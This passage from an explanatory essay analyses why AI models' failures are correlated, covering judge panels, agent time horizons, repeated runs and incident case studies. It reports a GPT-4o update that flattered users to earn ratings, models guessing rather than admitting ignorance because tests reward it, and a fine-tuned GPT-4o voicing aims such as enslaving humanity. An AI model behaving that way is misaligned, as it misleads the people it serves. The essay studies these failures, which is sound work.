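κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement is that chance for two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair, whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. κ is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for identical models that are fully confident.

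Researchers sorted 130 AI models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and does not establish why the mistakes were more similar.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 comparisons, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Five much smaller open models were right 66% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.20.

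This doesn't mean that the stronger models are more often wrong together. If two judges each have an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability

e² + ρe(1 − e).

This has the same form as the NASA formula, with ρe(1 − e) in place of the variance. It gives the chance that both models are wrong as about 5% for two of the leading models and 16% for two of the small ones. Better models therefore make fewer joint mistakes, but two independent judges as accurate as the leading models would both be wrong only 0.6% of the time.

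### Using one model to check another

If a leading judge is wrong in 8% of cases, and it and a second judge are both wrong in 5%, the second catches only about four in ten of the first one's mistakes. An equally accurate judge whose errors were independent of the first one's would catch more than nine in ten.

A weaker checker can sometimes catch more errors than a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. At the accuracies they measured, a small model would catch slightly more than half of a leading model's mistakes. But it would also object to about a third of correct answers, so it is useful only if someone can easily check its objections.

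Adding more judges does not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. To estimate how many independent judges k correlated ones are worth, Kohli uses

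k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The panel's nine judges have an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

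The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%. Kohli found that differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, but he measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. The relevant difficulty in the NASA model is how often *models* fail on an item, and people may find different items difficult.

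Other panels have done better and worse. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel still beat each judge on its own. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, Hossain and colleagues found that the three leading judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The NASA model predicts this if there are many items that most judges get wrong. A panel may still be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which judge is best.

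Shared mistakes also distort the scores models give each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because some of their mistakes matched the key, and models more accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too low. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%.

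Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on their agreement. The set must be large enough to contain some shared errors. If two judges are both wrong on 5% of cases, 100 examples will contain about five shared errors. If they are both wrong once in 10,000 cases, 100 examples will probably contain none, and the judges may look independent when they are not.

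## Do learned models fail at random or on the same tasks each time?

A majority vote among AI judges doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. Similarly, running one model several times can help only if its mistakes vary from run to run, because then a second attempt may succeed where the first one failed.

A success rate does not show whether an agent fails at random or on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts at a set of tasks. One could always succeed on the same half of the tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other has an even chance of success on every attempt at every task.

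| | All-or-nothing agent | Coin-flip agent |
|---|---|---|
| One try succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Two tries both succeed | 50% | 25% |
| At least one of ten tries succeeds | 50% | 99.9% |
| All ten tries succeed | 50% | 0.1% |

A programmer with good tests would prefer an agent that fails at random, because she can rerun it until the tests pass. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised would prefer one that fails on the same tasks each time, provided the company can find out which requests to keep away from it.

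Real agents fall somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds on a given task, and suppose that separate runs are independent. Averaged over all the tasks, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p).

This formula has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's for two separately written programs, with two runs of one agent in place of the programs. The variance measures how much the tasks differ. It is 0 for the coin-flip agent and 0.25, the maximum, for the all-or-nothing agent. Anyone who runs each task at least twice can therefore estimate how much of an agent's apparent randomness comes from differences between tasks and how much from chance within a task. A single run of each task can't separate the two, which has caused some confusion about how AI agents fail.

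### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks in software and related fields and records how long each task takes a human. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. METR fits a curve to this decline and reports an agent's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the curve. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, where the minutes are those a human would need. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

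S(t) = exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the same formula as for the smoke alarm, with h as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

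A constant rate is what one would expect if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents work this way and are bad at recovering from their own mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. At a constant rate, their success at twelve hours would have been 0.4%. (The essay gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length, where its own rule says to square it.)

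However, a very different account fits about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like the rating of a chess opponent, so longer tasks are harder, but the risk of failure doesn't build up minute by minute. In the simplest version, an agent with score h succeeds on a task with score t with probability h/(h + t). The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

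In early 2026 a researcher named Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the *Weibull* distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale, and κ determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate falls if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

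Ord then changed his mind and wrote that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". For a given 50% horizon, a falling rate means more success on longer tasks and less on shorter ones than he had predicted:

| Task length | Success at a constant rate | Success if κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 87% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 16% |

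If the failure rate really fell within each task, an agent that got through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second.

### Why a mixture looks like a falling rate

Ord had already described a problem with this reading in a footnote to his 2025 essay. Suppose half the tasks of every length are fiddly and half are routine, and the agent has a constant failure rate on each kind, with a half-life of 15 minutes on fiddly tasks and four hours on routine ones.

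| Task length | Success, fiddly | Success, routine | Success, all tasks | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 1.8% per minute |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 92% | 58% | 1.2% per minute |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 0.6% per minute |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 0.3% per minute |
| 4 hours | under 0.01% | 50% | 25% | 0.3% per minute |

The apparent failure rate starts at about 2.5% per minute and falls to about an eighth of that, even though the rate never changes within any task. The agent fails almost all the long fiddly tasks, so nearly all of its successes at two hours are on routine tasks, where its failure rate was low from the start. The bathtub curve can fall at the beginning for the same reason.

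Ruiqi Zhao shows that the problem is general. In Zhao's analysis, tasks differ in difficulty, and the failure rate within a task can rise, stay constant or fall. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, all three possibilities can produce the same METR curve. A Weibull fit with κ = 0.7 implies only that κ *within* tasks is at least 0.7, so it could equally be 1 or 2. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three possibilities, because the curves would be identical even with perfect measurement. Hamilton's fits are therefore compatible with a falling rate but are not evidence for one.

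One way around this is to record when each failure happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested eight models, mostly small or old, in a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. Agents had taken the small reward in about 6% of runs at the start and about 17% by the end, so the failure rate per step was far higher at the start than later. The drop may still come from pooling the models, since some gave in early much more often than others.

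### What repeated runs show

Repeated runs of the same tasks provide the missing information. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k),

where Z is the difficulty of that particular task and k plays the role of κ within a task. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(ct/s)^k), with c = 2^(1/k).

The probability that two runs of a task both succeed therefore equals the probability that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task c times as long. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks if long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulties. If the failure rate within tasks is constant, c is 2. It is larger if the rate falls and smaller if the rate rises. For an all-or-nothing agent, c is 1 because a second run always repeats the result of the first.

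The fiddly and routine tasks confirm this. On one-hour tasks, the probability that two runs both succeed is (0.06² + 0.84²)/2, or about 36%. A single run on two-hour tasks has the same success rate, so c is 2, and the method recovers the constant rate that was not visible in the curve.

Ruiqi Zhao applied it to two public releases of METR's data, which contain about 42,000 and 24,000 individual runs. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval for c entirely above 2, so there was no sign of a falling rate. In the earlier release, c was clearly below 2 for all five models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table converts the published estimates into values of c:

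| Model | c | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |

These agents are closer to the all-or-nothing agent than to the coin-flip agent. At the task length where GPT-5 succeeds half the time, its fitted curve implies that two runs of the same task both succeed about 44% of the time, compared with 50% for the all-or-nothing agent and 25% for the coin-flip agent. After a failure at that length, a second try at the same task would succeed only about 12% of the time.

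Two other analyses of METR's data, which Ruiqi Zhao cites, support this. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Merlet Echavarría compared the usual 50% horizon, the task length at which a single run succeeds half the time, with the length at which four runs all succeed half the time. The four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of about 2.4 on average. It would be four times shorter if failure rates were constant, and the two horizons would be equal if an agent's runs on each task either all succeeded or all failed.

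The estimates of c depend on several assumptions. Runs that start together may share a server problem, which makes them agree for reasons unrelated to the task and lowers c, so the table only pairs runs from different batches at least an hour apart. In METR's newer release, only three of the five leading models with enough data for this comparison had intervals below 2. When the analysis covered only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, the result disappeared for all ten leading models, although using fewer tasks also widens the intervals. The paper's single author used AI assistants for much of the derivation and code, then checked the results. The formula for c is easy to verify, but the data analysis needs an independent check.

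Even if c really is below 2, there are two possible explanations. Errors may compound, so that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it gets deeper into a task. Or a task's difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time a human needs for it, or have little to do with that time. As Ruiqi Zhao says, METR's data fit both explanations. Researchers could test between them by giving agents different lengths of the same task, such as the first half hour, the first hour and the whole task. Either way, an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

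### The hot mess measurements

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a related question about danger. A powerful AI could do harm by consistently pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. It could also do harm by being a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal at all. To see which is more likely, the team split models' errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

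error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of the error that comes from variance.

The measure has a simple meaning when each run either passes or fails. If a model passes a task with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p. The bias term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Over a set of tasks,

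error-incoherence = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p).

One measure of whether failures are random is the chance that a rerun of a task succeeds after the previous run failed. It is 0 for an agent that gets the same result on a task every time, and 0.5 for an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task. The measure also depends on accuracy. Even when luck alone decides every result, an agent with a 90% chance on every task scores 0.9 and one with a 10% chance scores 0.1.

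The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tests were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, and safety questions, such as how a model feels about being switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

In every kind of test, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. For the programming tasks, it means that rerunning the models corrected a larger share of failures where they had taken more steps.

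This seems to conflict with METR's data. On the fitted curve for GPT-5, the chance that a rerun succeeds after a failure falls as tasks get longer, from about 12% at the 50% horizon to about 4% at four times that length. But METR measures length by the time a human needs, while Hägele and colleagues measure it by the model's own reasoning or actions. A model might work longest on tasks it solves only some of the time and stop sooner on tasks far beyond its ability. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

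The multiple-choice results are also harder to interpret. A model that never finds the right answer but alternates between two wrong ones has some variance, even though rerunning it will not help. The team also ran each science or general knowledge question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so a model that always gave the same response to the same prompt could still show variance.

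### Is it just that hard questions take longer?

Critics objected that the main finding, that models are less consistent when they reason longer, may be trivial. Models reason longer about harder questions, and they may also be less sure of the answers. Difficulty would then explain both the longer reasoning and the inconsistency.

The team had anticipated this objection and split each model's attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than its median for that question and those with less. The longer attempts were markedly more inconsistent, while accuracy in the two groups was similar. Both groups contain the same questions, so the comparison rules out the simplest version of the objection.

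The finding that longer attempts are less consistent does not show that reasoning longer causes inconsistency. Perhaps a short argument can reach only one or two answers to a question, while a long argument can reach almost any answer. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, not because of anything peculiar to the model. A model may also reason longer on attempts that it has started badly. Raising the limit on reasoning made models reason longer, but error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that length itself is not the cause.

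Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. In a later summary, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which seems fair.

The clearest case of incoherence growing with size comes from an artificial experiment. The team trained small networks to imitate a standard procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface, proposing one step at a time from 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, bias shrank much faster than variance. The team takes this to mean that a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably.

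But these networks always chose their most likely output, so a rerun from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. All the variance came from differences between starting points. A network would count as incoherent in this experiment if it missed to the left from one starting point and to the right from another, even if it repeated those misses exactly on every run. In an ordinary program, that would be a systematic failure on particular inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models behave more randomly on a given task.

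### What averaging removes

To test whether averaging helps, the team also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, but the bias did not change.

Suppose bias and variance each contribute half of a model's error. Averaging ten answers leaves all of the bias and a tenth of the variance, so the error falls by 45%. Averaging more answers can never bring the total reduction above 50%. With ten answers, error-incoherence drops from 50% to 9%, and nearly all the remaining error is bias.

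Averaging several runs of one model thus can't remove the errors the runs share, just as installing several smoke alarms of one design can't remove a flaw in that design. Averaging is also often impossible for agents because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again. For example, a company can't average ten different refunds to the same customer after paying them.

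### What the ratio leaves out

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how often the model errs. Suppose an old model's error consists of 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, while a new model's consists of 0.01 from bias and 0.03 from variance. Error-incoherence has tripled from 25% to 75%, even though the new model has less bias and less variance. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0. Hägele and colleagues accept this and say they chose a ratio to separate the type of error from its frequency. Judging whether a model is dangerous still requires knowing the frequency of its errors and how much harm each one does.

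The team concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of unintended goals. Critics thought this conclusion went much too far, and their objection has some merit. A model that picks the wrong answer to a chemistry question probably lacks knowledge, and we can learn little from its mistakes about what it would do if it had a harmful goal and the ability to pursue it. The results are at best weak evidence about far more capable systems.

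Hägele and colleagues caution that bias can come from a model failing to learn its training goal or from developers giving it the wrong goal. Their tests had clear right answers, so they believe the training goals were not meaningfully wrong. Where the goals are wrong, they worry that this second source of bias will come to dominate. Better models have less variance and learn their training goal more accurately, but neither improvement corrects the goal. A model that accurately learned a wrong goal would resemble the navigation units on Ariane 5, which did exactly what their specification required.

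### How consistent are agents in practice?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which they changed bookings and issued refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times.

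If p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeed, the task's consistency score is

(2p̂ − 1)².

Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The agent's *outcome consistency* is the average of these scores over all tasks. The all-or-nothing agent would score 1. The coin-flip agent would score about 0.2 rather than 0, because five coin tosses sometimes land the same way by luck.

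Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs can vary more. The consistency formula may also contribute, because an agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect consistency score, and weaker agents presumably do this more often.

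Most of these differences did not come from deliberate randomness. A language model normally chooses each word by a weighted random draw, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The team set it to zero wherever the provider allowed, which makes the model always take the most likely word. The reasoning models had no such setting, so the team left them at their defaults. Even at zero, some variation remains because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and on a busy server that order can depend on other people's requests. A tiny difference can change one word, which may change everything the agent does afterwards.

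The low consistency here and the 83% unanimity in METR's data can both be right. METR's tasks range from trivial ones to ones that take many hours, so a model will pass or fail many of them nearly every time. Runs can differ more on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. How random an agent looks therefore depends partly on which tasks the testers choose, just as a failure rate depends on the operational profile.

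Rabanser and colleagues count safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. Their definition of safety requires only that an agent seldom break rules, such as the rule to check a customer's identity, and do little harm when it does. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, so in practice they treat it as a separate requirement, much as Leveson does. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share.

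### Chance as part of the design

Some failures of learned models clearly involve chance. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question in 1 run out of 100, nobody can predict which run it will be. This seems similar to the random failure of a worn part.

The resemblance is superficial because two copies of the model, unlike two worn alarms, have the same internal numbers. Under the same settings, each copy has the same 1% chance of giving the dangerous answer. Training and the developers' settings fixed those odds, although a random draw determines which run fails. Only a change to the model or to the system around it can alter the odds. In the failure-probability formula, f(x) is 0.01 for this question, and that value is part of the design, just as code is.

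Chance makes such a flaw harder to find and its fix harder to check. An engineer who asks the question once will probably see a good answer even if the flaw is there, so one good answer after a fix doesn't show that the fix worked. By the 3/n rule, the engineer needs about 300 good answers in a row to be 95% confident that the chance of a dangerous one is now below 1%, and those 300 runs test only one question.

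## Where do the failures of learned systems come from, and does patching remove them?

If a language model gives a dangerous answer in 1 run out of 100, something in its training should explain that rate. Developers and researchers have traced several failures of learned systems to particular decisions, such as a change in what the training rewarded. Few of these explanations are as exact as identifying a missing line of code, and removing the suspected cause has not always stopped the behaviour.

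### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it pleased users when it should have been candid. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw a possible danger to mental health, and noted that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

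OpenAI thinks the behaviour came from *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which the model writes answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

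An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer wins only if

0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w,

which means that w must be below 2/7, or about 29%. A team that tries the ratings at a weight of 20% will find that candid answers still win. So will a team that tries some other signal with the same bias at 20%. If the company then puts both into one release, the two signals have 40% of the weight and flattery wins. OpenAI's process had this weakness, since its developers tested many small changes separately before combining them. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself.

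The combined model also did well in most of the tests before launch. Its results on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had reacted well. The company's own description of how its models should behave discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no test required for launch measured it. The Mars Polar Lander failure was different because the relevant rule was missing from the software's specification.

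The A/B test was also a poor check on this flaw because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. If users gave flawed answers a thumbs-up, the flaw would improve the test result.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let bad behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good.

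The diagnosis is plausible but not firmly established. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". In its first, vaguer explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Restoring the old version does not confirm either account, because it undid all the changes at once. To find out which ones mattered, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with each change left out in turn, and it has not reported doing so.

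This looks like a design flaw, even though the exact cause is uncertain. Everyone got the same model, so chance affected only which conversations went badly. The tendency arrived with one release, and OpenAI removed it by withdrawing that release.

### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop for school buses and then drive on too soon. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, describes one case in Atlanta. The car had stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought other incidents were very likely to have occurred, because Waymo's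 cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. After that release, but not before, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to let it through.

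Each part of this seems reasonable alone, since it is good for a taxi to keep out of a bus's way and developers regularly try to improve predictions. The harm came from the combination, as in Leveson's component interaction accidents, although there were no collisions. Waymo's diagnosis is more specific than OpenAI's because Waymo identified the release, the feature and how they interacted, but it is still the company's own account.

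Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It filed the recall on 10 December. Police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the old behaviour, the last on 14 November.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, after the company wrote to the school district on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (Transport Topics, 2025) reports the district's reply that five of its 19 documented violations had happened after that letter. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet. On 24 November, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had put an appropriate fix in place. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally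 Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. That makes 14 violations up to the letter and ten in the roughly ten weeks after it, a period that included the Christmas holidays.

One of the later cases shows why the update was not enough. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for an oncoming school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based partly on video. The car asked a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

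The November update probably worked as Waymo intended, but it could not prevent this incident because the car moved off for a different reason. The Therac-25's second software fault likewise produced the same hazard as its first. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others.

The assistant's mistake is hard to classify because the standards disagree about human slips. Chance may determine which question an assistant gets wrong, but Waymo's designers decided that one wrong answer would be enough to send a stopped car past a school bus. Asking a second assistant might not help much if both were looking at the same unclear picture. Almost six weeks before the January incident, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), in which it first asked what part remote assistants played in deciding whether a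 car could pass a stopped bus.

The incidents continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported one on 25 March, while children were boarding. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* had already concluded that the recall failed to fully address the issue. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after November 2025. That was not true of the incidents Austin had counted in January, so many of the incidents must have happened later or elsewhere.

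Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The useful figure would be the number of stopped school buses the cars had met, which NHTSA requested in its December 2025 letter.

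The original behaviour was clearly a design flaw, not a random fault in individual cars. Taking the offending cars off the road one by one would have left the rest of the fleet running the same software. Correcting that one flaw still did not make the cars safe around school buses.

### Why guessing pays

Language models often *hallucinate*, or state plausible falsehoods as facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues trace this to how developers train and score the models. Their argument covers both the first stage of training and what happens later.

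In the first stage, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. To produce only true statements, it would have to be able to tell true ones from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the model into a judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test the judge on a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible falsehoods, and prove that

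generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of true statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. There are usually many more plausible false statements than true ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If the model is also well calibrated, it must generate falsehoods about twice as often as the judge makes mistakes.

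Mistakes about some facts are unavoidable at this stage. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it can know the birthday only if it was in the training data. Kalai and colleagues apply Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. They expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once.

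Developers could use later training to teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with a chance c of being right scores c on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so guessing is the better strategy even if c is tiny. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten widely used tests gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

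They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score from answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t at 75%, a mistake costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure should decline.

Alongside the paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column is the score with one point deducted for each mistake, which corresponds to t = 50%.

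| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

Judged only by its right answers, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong ones.

The mathematics supports the first part of the argument well, at least for facts without a pattern. The second part is a persuasive account of incentives, but not an experiment. The two models in the table differ in many ways besides how often they decline to answer. A better test would train the same model under both scoring rules and compare how often it made things up.

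If the account is right, the habit of guessing is a design flaw, and the model is reliably doing what its tests reward. The particular guess can still be random. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave a different wrong date each time. Running the model several times could therefore reveal that it was guessing, but a majority vote would not produce the right date. The model's lack of knowledge doesn't fit well as either a design flaw or a random failure, because no part of the model has malfunctioned and no change of scoring can supply a fact it never saw. A better design could only get the model to say that it doesn't know the date.

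### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest evidence about causes comes from experiments in which researchers create a failure on purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming.

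On eight questions that the team had selected, about 20% of the model's answers were *misaligned*, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, so the 20% figure is partly a result of choosing revealing questions. But 6% is still a lot for a model whose extra training covered only code.

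The insecure code alone did not cause the effect. In another version of the experiment, the code was the same but the user said they needed insecure examples for a security class, and the model trained on those conversations did not become broadly misaligned. Apparently the original training taught the model something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

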